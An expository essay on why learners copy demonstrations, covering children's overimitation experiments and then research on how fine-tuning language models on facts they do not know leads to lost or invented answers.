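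The most telling experiment on overimitation is by Nielsen and Blank (2011). Children watched two adults get a reward out of a container, one with unnecessary actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the unnecessary actions if the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, and omitted them if that adult left. Every child had just seen someone succeed without these actions, so those who copied them probably didn't think they were needed to get the reward. The children also probably didn't see the actions as a rule for everyone, because such a rule should still apply after one adult leaves, although a child might reasonably conclude that the remaining adult's way was the one to follow.

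But an audience can't be the whole explanation. Many children in Lyons's covert check still pulled the bolt when they thought nobody was interested, and visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already walked away. The demonstrator's kindness also matters less than one would expect. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied antisocial demonstrators as much as prosocial ones, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew of more than one solution.

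Children with autism provide a less direct test. Over and Carpenter suggest that these children may lack a strong social motivation to be like others, in which case they should overimitate less. According to Hoehl and colleagues, some studies have found that they do, while others have found no difference. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement, since the imitation of higher-functioning groups is generally closer to that of other children.

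The protests at the puppet are harder for the affiliative account to explain. Over and Carpenter would say that children often want both to learn and to belong, and that a child who wants both will learn how "we" do things. They cite a study in which children protested when members of their own group broke a convention, but not when outsiders did. Hoehl and colleagues reply that wanting to be like the adult wouldn't be enough to make a child protest. The child would also have to assume that the adult wants everybody to tap the box, and feel responsible for making sure they do. A child who thinks this way already treats tapping as a norm. The two sides now disagree mostly about whether norms need a separate explanation.

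### Do children need a teacher?

According to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, children expect to learn something of general use when an adult makes eye contact or speaks to them directly, such as what an object is for or how people in their community handle it, so if the adult then does something with no obvious purpose, they take it to be part of the lesson. In support of this, 14-month-olds were more likely to copy an adult who switched on a lamp with her head if she communicated with them than if they just happened to see her do it. The distance between infant and adult also differed between these conditions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

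The theory implies that older children should overimitate much less when nobody is teaching. Researchers had an adult teach a second adult while four-year-olds watched, and they still copied the useless actions. But the children could see that teaching was going on, so this result is compatible with the theory.

Hoehl and other colleagues (2014) tested whether five-year-olds would copy useless actions even when the adult wasn't teaching them. Some children first saw a friendly adult who had played a warm-up game with them and spoke to them during the demonstration. Others first saw a stranger who never spoke to them or met their eyes. Both adults used several useless actions and one necessary one to get a token out of a puzzle box, then left the child alone with the box. The children copied the useless actions about equally often in both cases.

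Next, a second adult showed the children the efficient method. If this adult addressed them, they readily switched to it. If the second adult was uncommunicative and the first had been friendly, the children kept performing the useless actions, even though they were alone and free to get the token however they liked. Communication thus did little to start overimitation but much to end it, which is almost the opposite of the usual worry that teaching makes children copy too much.

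Marsh and colleagues also found that eye contact can reduce copying. Their demonstrator looked up at the child just before either the useless action or a useful one. The timing made no difference to younger children, but older children copied a useless action less often when she had looked at them just before it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They guess that her look made the older children think about the action and notice that it was pointless.

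### What children already know

A child who has opened the box before has less need of the adult's help. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) let some five-year-olds explore a reward container, while others watched a puppet open it. All the children later saw alternative methods that included useless actions. Those who had learned from the puppet often added the useless actions and switched between methods from one attempt to the next, while those who had explored the container themselves were less likely to adopt the useless actions.

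Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) compared the causal and social explanations more directly. They reasoned that keeping the reward in plain view should reduce copying if children copy because they are confused, but not if they copy to follow a norm. Five-year-olds who could see the reward throughout still overimitated, even when they were alone. But children who saw the efficient method first mostly skipped the useless actions, even after a second adult demonstrated them.

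The children may have learned from the efficient demonstration how the box worked, or they may have inferred that the purpose of the exercise was to get the reward. Hoehl and colleagues prefer the second interpretation, which also explains what happens when the order is reversed. A child who first sees an adult perform obviously pointless actions has some reason to think that the actions are the purpose of the exercise.

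Prior knowledge doesn't always stop children from overimitating. In a study by Nielsen and Tomaselli, children discovered an efficient method on their own and then switched to an adult's more complicated one. The preschoolers tested by Speidel and colleagues did the same. They were younger than the children in Schleihauf's study, and Speidel and colleagues defined overimitation more broadly, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Marin and colleagues reviewed more recent work and concluded that familiarity with an object does not eliminate overimitation.

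### Does copying everything pay?

Why people have this habit is a separate question from what a child is thinking at the puzzle box. A common answer is that the habit helps people learn techniques that nobody fully understands.

The standard example is cassava, a tropical root whose bitter varieties can release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate out the liquid, and let the solid part stand for two days before baking it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness over several years. A cook who skipped the two-day wait would save time and notice nothing wrong. A daughter is therefore safest doing everything her mother does, including steps that neither of them can explain.

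Horner and Whiten called this strategy "copy-all, refine later". In simple terms, if $p$ is the probability that an apparently useless step matters, $L$ is the loss from leaving it out, and $c$ is the cost of performing it, then copying the step pays when

$$pL > c$$

Waiting two days is a real drawback, but poisoning is far worse, so copying is worthwhile even if $p$ is fairly small. Copying a tap on a lid takes almost no effort.

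A selective learner would do just as well by copying every step when the workings are hidden and dropping the useless ones when they are visible, as Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees did. This learner would prepare cassava safely and also skip the taps on a clear box, where $p$ is close to zero. The cassava example therefore explains only why people should copy on opaque tasks, which by definition isn't overimitation. To explain copying on transparent tasks as well, one has to add that working out $p$ for each step is so difficult or unreliable that a child does better not to try. That may be true of a young child surrounded by devices with hidden workings, such as remote controls, but it's harder to believe of a clear box with a barrier in it, which chimpanzees understand.

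Older children seem to adjust their copying to the task. Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018), in *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, gave 165 children aged four to seven either the opaque or the transparent version of Horner and Whiten's box. Every child saw one adult use an inefficient method and another use an efficient one. In some conditions, the child also saw the experimenter teach the inefficient method to the first adult. Six- and seven-year-olds copied more useless actions when the box was opaque, and more when they had watched the teaching. Neither factor made a difference to four- and five-year-olds. Children may begin with a crude rule and become more discriminating as they get older. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences is Influenced by Statistical and Pedagogical Evidence*,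 also found that children's copying depends on the evidence about which actions work.

The "refine later" part of the strategy has less support. Adults copy more useless steps than children do on the standard transparent box, when they should copy fewer if people gradually weeded those steps out. But adults in these experiments usually face an unfamiliar box and get only a few attempts, so they have little opportunity to refine anything.

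Learning customs is a better reason to copy steps that visibly do nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* mentions clinking glasses before a drink and bowing in greeting. A selective learner who dropped every action without a physical effect would never pick up either custom, and other people might think the learner rude. The learner couldn't discover this social consequence by examining the objects involved. Copying physically useless actions may therefore be worthwhile even when the learner fully understands the mechanics.

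None of this establishes that evolution favored imitation because it spreads culture. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* cites Heyes's argument that selective copying may depend on general abilities such as attention rather than on anything specialized for cultural learning. If so, children's good judgment about whom and when to copy is weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation than it appears.

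### How the explanations combine

Since no single explanation covers every result, Hoehl and colleagues propose a combination. They assume that children in these experiments normally want to go along with the adult. If going along would harm someone, this motive weakens and children copy little. If the adult stays to watch or speaks of the task as a custom, children copy a great deal, including actions that never touch the box. In other cases, how much children copy depends on their goal. Those intent on getting the reward, perhaps because they saw an efficient method first, mostly leave out the useless actions, while those in a playful setting still copy them.

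This proposal fits most of the evidence, partly because it is so flexible. Researchers can't directly observe how much pressure a child feels or what the child's goal is, so they may infer both from the copying they are trying to explain. Lyons's warning experiment is also hard for the proposal to explain. The children were alone and had been told to leave out silly actions, which should have focused them on getting the turtle, yet they kept copying. A wish to go along with the adult doesn't explain this well, because copying went against the adult's instructions, and a better explanation is that the children were unsure what the bolt did.

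The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of automatic causal encoding. Watching an adult handle an unfamiliar object probably makes children doubt their own judgment about how it works, but this is not the only cause of overimitation, and children can often avoid it. The normative explanation best accounts for the protests and the effect of calling a game "daxing", while the affiliative explanation best accounts for the children who changed methods according to which adult stayed in the room. Natural pedagogy has the least support of the four as a cause of overimitation, since children copy strangers who ignore them. Teaching matters more when a child has to choose between two methods.

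Marin and colleagues are more cautious, and argue that researchers can say little reliably about causes because studies use different methods. They also suggest that some children may copy because they hope to keep the prize, a possibility that all four explanations neglect. Repeating the Igloo experiment with the adult in the room would at least help to separate false beliefs from social pressure. Hoehl and colleagues predict that with enough pressure, children would copy the useless action even across the gap.

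## Demonstrations that contain facts the model does not know

Researchers who study fine-tuning test the base model before training to learn which facts in the demonstrations it can already produce. This test is their version of the baseline groups in puzzle-box studies. They then train copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and compare the copies' mistakes.

### How researchers decide what a model knows

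Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a test of whether a model knows a fact, which several later groups have reused. It works for questions with one short answer, such as "Where is Paris located?". A base model may not answer a question given on its own, so the researchers first showed it four similar questions with their answers. The choice of examples affects the model's answer, so they repeated this with ten different sets of four.

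With each set, they collected one answer at temperature 0, where the model always continues with its most probable token, and 16 answers at temperature 0.5, where it picks tokens partly at random. That makes 170 answers per question. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The results put each fact in one of four categories:

| Category | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Example |
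|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but the model sometimes answered Belmopan) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but other answers included actor and musician) |
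| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the answers included Louisiana and Texas) |

This standard is generous, because a single right answer out of 170 makes a fact at least WeaklyKnown. Even so, about a third of the questions were Unknown. Some of those labels are probably wrong. When the researchers inspected 100 answers that didn't match the reference, ten were paraphrases of the right answer, or more specific or less specific versions of it. The question about Benedict is also ambiguous, because several places have that name. But the category is reliable overall, since the models answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly, even after fine-tuning.

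A real chat demonstration is harder to test because it contains many facts. Becker and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to split each Open Assistant response into separate claims, about 18 per response. They set aside claims that require no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. By this standard, the base model Qwen 3 4B knew 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge.

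One demonstration contained the claim that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. In all ten answers, the base model gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the claim was true but unknown to the model. Another contained the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the answers to three questions included a wrong city, so the claim failed the test. A nearly identical claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw passed because its questions happened to include the name Kraków. Such mistakes are fairly common. Almost a fifth of the rejected claims had no contradicting answers, only too few supporting ones.

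Both tests can also miss facts that a model has stored but can't recall when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction. A model might say where Oasis played its first gig, for example, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

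GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent unless they reasoned before answering. Gekhman's test uses a much looser standard, in which one right answer in 170 is enough for a fact to count as known, so some of the facts they failed to recall would probably have passed it. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts, so in the small models that most fine-tuning experiments use, an unknown fact is more likely to be missing altogether.

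### The first controlled experiment

Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-M, a base model from Google, on questions about 12 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels. Every training set had 6,142 questions, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. The researchers trained each copy of the model for 50 epochs (full passes through the training set), by which point it could reproduce every training answer.

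The researchers then tested the copies on people and places that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. That data did not contain the answers, so a copy could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. A copy that scored lower than another must have missed questions that the base model had the knowledge to answer, so they treat a drop in test accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

The copies learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when a copy had learned most of its known facts but few of its Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the Unknown facts had lowered test accuracy a lot, and more so in training sets that contained more of them. The accuracy of copies trained only on the known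 facts barely declined over the same period, so long training was not enough to cause the drop.

The researchers also trained copies on a single category at a time. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Facts in the training set | At the development peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

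The test accuracy of the copy trained only on Unknown facts fell from 37.5 percent at its peak to 25.8 percent by the end of training. At the peak, the copy answered 95.6 percent of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, so demonstrations of facts it didn't know had taught it how to answer questions. By the end, it answered only 55.8 percent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, having lost many answers that the base model gave every time at temperature 0.

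The best training set consisted of MaybeKnown facts. Copies trained on HighlyKnown facts did very well on other HighlyKnown facts, but they correctly answered about 60 percent of the MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 70 percent for copies trained on MaybeKnown facts. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably apparently helps it produce other facts of that kind.

To measure the effect of learning each kind of fact, the researchers fitted a regression to the accuracy of all their mixed training sets after every epoch:

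$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned to answer correctly so far. Suppose half of the training set is known and half is Unknown. Once the model has learned the known half and none of the other, the formula gives

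$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 = 40.55$$

After it has learned the Unknown half as well, the formula gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

Learning the Unknown half lowers accuracy by about four points, which more than cancels the benefit of the known half. In the actual half-and-half experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The formula underestimates both figures by more than two points, but it predicts the size of the drop almost exactly.

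A regression like this can't prove that the Unknown facts caused the drop, because a model learns more of them the longer it trains. The runs without Unknown facts are better evidence that they did. The same pattern appeared on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. There the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so learning the Unknown half would lower accuracy by only 1.5 points. Training on the locations of unfamiliar towns can therefore make a model slightly worse at naming authors.

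### Later experiments on lost answers

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models: Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The replication is not fully independent, because Gekhman took part in both studies, but the models were different and the test was cleaner. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The base model had consistently answered all of these correctly, so almost any wrong answer meant that the model had lost a fact it knew before fine-tuning.

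In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-back facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at about 96 percent. The larger models showed the same pattern.

The decline began after one or two epochs, far fewer than in the original experiment, but each epoch included many more updates to the model's parameters. Gekhman and colleagues updated the parameters once for every 128 examples, or about 48 times per epoch. Kaplan and colleagues did so once for every 16 examples, or 1,000 times per epoch, and used a higher learning rate. Two and a half of Kaplan's epochs therefore included about as many updates as all 50 of Gekhman's. In both experiments, the harm came after the model had learned most of the known facts, but a developer could reach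 that point within a few epochs.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level that any of their training runs reached. Fine-tuning had at first made the model better at answering, so this was only about 2.5 points below the base model's accuracy. These runs compared training methods rather than sets of facts, so they don't show how much of the loss the unknown facts caused. The researchers add that the model may still store some of the lost answers but have become worse at recalling them.

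In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of testing what a model knows by inventing the facts. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through additional pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about all four attributes and tested it on known people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

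When every fine-tuning question was about a known person, the model got 54.9 percent of the test birth years right. When the researchers replaced only the birth-year questions with ones about unknown people, this fell to 25.2 percent. Accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by more than half when its questions were replaced. The three attributes whose questions still involved known people lost about three points at most. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions fell from 19.9 percent to between 14.3 and 17.9 percent, depending on which attribute's questions were replaced. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real facts.

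Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unknown people within one attribute. When they kept the questions about known people in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people were in the majority. When they removed those questions, accuracy fell sharply even with only a few unknown people. They conclude that the number of unknown facts in a training set matters less than whether some type of fact is entirely unknown. Gekhman and colleagues had spread their Unknown facts evenly across question types, so their mixed training sets could not have shown this. But removing the questions about known people also gave Dang and colleagues' model far less practice at that type of question, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

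### Losing an answer and inventing one

In all of these experiments, hallucination means giving a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, a definition that Kaplan and colleagues state explicitly. A person who asks a chatbot about the obscure botanist is more likely to encounter a different case, in which the model never knew her birth year but states one anyway.

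These two outcomes need not occur together. A model could keep every fact it had and still start inventing birth years for people it knows nothing about, or it could forget many facts and say that it doesn't know them. Accuracy on short questions measures only the lost facts. A model that said "I don't know" when asked about Benedict before training and "Texas" afterwards would score zero both times. Researchers who want to measure invention need to count refusals and false claims separately, or ask questions that have no true answer.

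Becker and colleagues did both in an experiment on real instruction data. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same Open Assistant demonstrations. Of the claims that required knowledge, all were known in one version, half in another, and none in the third. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals.

The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and for descriptions of 500 other real-world subjects from the WildHalu benchmark, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automated fact-checker compared each claim with evidence from Wikipedia or a web search. The percentages below leave out refusals and claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted.

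| Known claims in training | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 (51.8%) | 97 | 5,418 (84.7%) |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 (39.5%) | 45 | 5,806 (78.7%) |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 (39.1%) | 22 | 4,458 (79.0%) |

The refusals changed most. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The model trained on an even mixture of known and unknown claims declined only 13, although its training set had just as many examples of refusing. So how often a model refuses depends on whether the other demonstrations stay within what it knows, as well as on the number of refusals in the training set.

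Because it refused more often, the cautious model made fewer supported claims in its biographies, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the model trained on the mixture. But the percentages imply that the mixture-trained model also made about 6,500 false claims, compared with about 2,500 for the cautious one. Using it instead of the cautious model would have given a user roughly 1,600 more true claims and 4,000 more false ones. Some of the cautious model's higher accuracy probably comes from declining the hardest subjects, rather than from describing the same people more accurately.

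The share of supported claims was almost the same when half of the claims in the demonstrations were known as when none were, so nearly all of the improvement came from raising the known share from 50 to 100 percent. Responses averaged 16.5 claims in the fully known version and 12.6 in the fully unknown one, because the demonstrations contained fewer unknown claims to keep. This difference may explain why the model trained only on unknown claims also made fewer supported claims than the one trained on the mixture.

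It is unclear whether a false claim in a biography is a fact the model lost or one it invented, because nobody checked what the base model would have said about that person. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem, since there is no fact to lose. When Becker and colleagues asked about made-up concepts, the model trained only on known claims refused more often than models given ordinary fine-tuning. The models trained on unknown claims did not refuse more often, and they were more likely to refuse questions that had an answer. This is the clearest evidence that unknown facts in demonstrations encourage a model to invent answers, though it comes from one small model and one dataset.

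An earlier experiment on long answers supports the same conclusion. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on detailed human-written answers full of specialist facts. They scored each claim's familiarity using the probabilities the model assigned to the claim's words, and treated the least certain quarter of claims as unfamiliar. Because this cutoff is relative, the model may have been able to produce some of those claims if asked.

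As the amount of fine-tuning data containing unfamiliar claims increased from 10 to 100 percent of the full set, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5 to 50.2 percent. On WildHalu it fell from 82.2 to 73.8 percent. When the unfamiliar claims were removed, adding more data made the model more truthful, so the amount of training did not cause the decline. But a GPT-4o judge told to ignore accuracy also rated the answers less helpful. The unfamiliar details had evidently taught the model to give answers that were fuller but less accurate.

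Wu and colleagues report that the harm had already appeared after only three epochs of training. In their example from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations, a response about brain cells cites a 2009 paper by Klämbt. A model that has hardly encountered this paper can learn from the citation that a good answer cites a paper, but it can't learn much about brain cells.

### Larger models and other kinds of text

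Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on a model with 32 billion, which is still small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026. Larger models should lack fewer of the facts in a typical demonstration, but they may still fail to recall facts they have learned, and none of these experiments separated the two problems. Gekhman's results hint that unreliable recall may also do harm. Training on WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model could produce only occasionally, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points between its peak and the end of training, about a third as much as training on Unknown facts.

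The experiments also covered a narrow range of tasks. Those that measured lost answers mostly used questions with answers of a few words, and those that used long answers tested models on descriptions of a single person, place or thing. Few tested models on explaining an argument, writing a program or summarizing a field of research.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, studied a wider range of subjects but had less control over the training data. They tested 18 models on paragraphs about 2,500 concepts from engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Seven had received extra training on scientific text, and the researchers compared these with the general models they came from. When an automated checker used survey papers as evidence, the science-trained models had a slightly lower median factual accuracy (0.632)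 than the general models (0.667). The result varied between pairs, and the science-trained SciTulu 7B scored slightly higher than its general counterpart.

The researchers also asked the models for references and checked whether the cited papers existed. All seven science-trained models did worse than their counterparts on this test. A model that cites a nonexistent paper has invented something rather than forgotten a fact, so this result is directly relevant to the second outcome.

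But Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not test which scientific facts the general models already knew, and the developers of the science-trained models had used different data and methods, so the lower scores could have many causes besides unknown facts. The automated accuracy scores are also rough. People with degrees in the relevant fields judged a sample of the claims, and their verdicts agreed only weakly with those of the automated checkers and not much better with one another.

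## Why training on unknown facts leads to false answers

A fine-tuned model can give a false answer because it has lost a fact it used to know, or because it answers a question whose answer it never knew. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and most fit one of these errors better than the other. The model may copy the demonstrator's habit of answering without having the demonstrator's information. It may learn a stock response for unfamiliar questions. New facts may damage old ones that the model stores in a similar form. Or the model may give the answer to one training question in response to another.

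### Guessing what the demonstrator knew

The writer who looked up the botanist had information that the model lacks. Call this hidden information $h$. If $x$ is the request and $y$ is the response, the probability that a demonstrator would write $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Here $P(h \mid x)$ is how likely each possible piece of information $h$ is, given only the request $x$, and $P(y \mid x, h)$ is how likely a demonstrator with that information is to write $y$. The learner is given $x$ but never $h$, so the SFT loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match this sum.

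One way to sample from the sum is to draw $h$ at random from $P(h \mid x)$ and then write what a demonstrator with that information would write. A language model doesn't carry out these two steps separately, but a perfect imitator gives each answer as often as it would if it picked a plausible fact at random and then wrote as though it had looked that fact up.

Suppose the model gives the botanist's birth year a 40 percent chance of being 1845, 30 percent for 1846, 20 percent for 1847 and 10 percent for 1848. A demonstrator who had looked up any of these years would state it flatly, and none would write "probably in the mid-1840s". The learner therefore writes "She was born in 1845" in 40 percent of its answers, "She was born in 1846" in 30 percent, and so on. If its beliefs are accurate, so that in many such cases the first year is right 40 percent of the time, the second 30 percent, and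 so on, the chance that a sampled answer is right is

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

The answer is wrong 70 percent of the time. Always giving the most probable year would lower the error rate to 60 percent, but the answer would sound just as certain.

The loss also penalizes caution. A model that began half of its replies with "I don't know" would halve the probability of every demonstrated answer, adding $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to the loss on each example. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would only bring the learner closer to the same sum. The error rate depends on how much the demonstrator knew that the learner doesn't. If the model had given 1845 a probability of 95 percent and 1846 the other 5, a sampled answer would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time.

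John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a lecture on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a demonstration correctly gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction, and the graph contains this fact, the model learns to report what is in the graph. If another demonstration correctly gives the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the graph doesn't contain it, the model learns to produce a title whether or not the graph has one.

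Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the demonstrations. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Schulman also warned of the opposite error, in which training on wrong answers leads a model to withhold information it has. This could happen when the demonstrator knows less than the model.

This explanation can hold even if the model can tell what it doesn't know. In the same lecture, Schulman said that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. But an informed demonstrator answers without hedging whether or not the model knows the fact, so ordinary demonstrations don't train the model to use that estimate.

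### Taking a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an imitator of this kind can make a second mistake after the guess. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert which box has the prize, and the expert always opens that one. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert was told.

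Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the expert opens. In the records, $a$ always matches $\theta$, so the model correctly learns that

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$$

When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick a box at random. But if it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in whichever box it picked. The real chance is still one half. To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, which has effects on the world but carries no information about where the prize already was:

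$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A model writing a biography is in a similar position. During training, a demonstrator had looked up every birth year that appeared earlier in the text. When the model writes a biography itself, it uses the year it has just guessed in the same way it used those years. After guessing that a botanist was born in 1847, it may add that she published her first book in 1872, at the age of 25, and the consistent dates make the passage look better researched than it is.

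A small simulation shows how strong this effect can be. An agent chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time while the others pay out 25 percent. The imaginary expert knows which machine is best, and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the agent treats its own choices as the expert's, then each time it plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any one of the others, by six. A loss should cut those odds to a third, so the agent ends up doubling the odds on a machine that just failed to pay.

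In one run of 20 rounds, this agent played the same poor machine 19 times and won five times. It settled mainly on a poor machine in two of its three runs. An agent that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three of its runs. With only three runs per agent, the simulation is just an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how those runs turned out.

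Ortega and colleagues also show that guessing can be useful. In Thompson sampling, a well-known strategy for problems like the slot machines, the player draws a possible answer at random and acts on it. This works because the payouts correct bad guesses. A model writing about an obscure botanist usually gets no such correction before a reader sees the result.

The second mistake matters little when the prompt contains most of what the demonstrator knew, for instance the encyclopedia entry. It can be serious when the prompt is only a name. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't fix it, because the records still lack the information that explained the demonstrator's choices.

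### A default response to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues propose a more specific account of what a model learns from demonstrations it has no basis for. On familiar training questions, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, so fine-tuning can build on the link. On unfamiliar ones there is little to build on. The model can still lower its loss by learning one response pattern that does as well as possible across all the unfamiliar examples, without regard to what any of them asks. In the researchers' notation, this "blind guess" is

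$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the demonstrated answer to question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The formula gives the probabilities $P(y)$ that minimize the total loss when the model must use the same probabilities for every question. In SFT, these are the frequencies of the answers in the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model defaults to these probabilities whenever it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

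To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly. In the other, they were spread evenly only across the familiar questions, while half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. A model that knows none of the unfamiliar answers has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, on each of those questions if it gives all four letters equal probability. On the second training set, it can halve this to $\ln 2$ by giving B and C equal probability and ruling out A and D, without learning anything about the questions.

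Both models favored the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C. The two models came from the same base model, so the difference must have come from fine-tuning.

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and labeled the training questions in three ways:

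| Labels in training | Responses to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not depend on familiarity |

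The second and third training sets contained the same number of "I don't know" responses, but the model learned when to use them only from the second. This is consistent with what Becker and colleagues later found, that a model can be trained on many refusals and still rarely refuse. The result also confirms that the model can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, since otherwise it could not have applied what it learned to new questions.

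The default response is closely related to guessing. When a model has no specific information about a question, its distribution over $h$ is the same for every such question, and sampling from it produces a blind guess. Kang and colleagues add that fine-tuning helps determine the guess. If most of the obscure people in a training set were born in the 1840s, the model may tend to guess the 1840s for an obscure person born a century later.

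In longer answers, the default can include how much detail to give. The paper illustrates this with a demonstration about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian killed by a car in Great Britain. A model trained on detailed demonstrations like this one describes the former first lady Edith Wilson at similar length and falsely identifies her as Lyndon Johnson's wife. A model trained on brief demonstrations describes her only as a former first lady, which is true.

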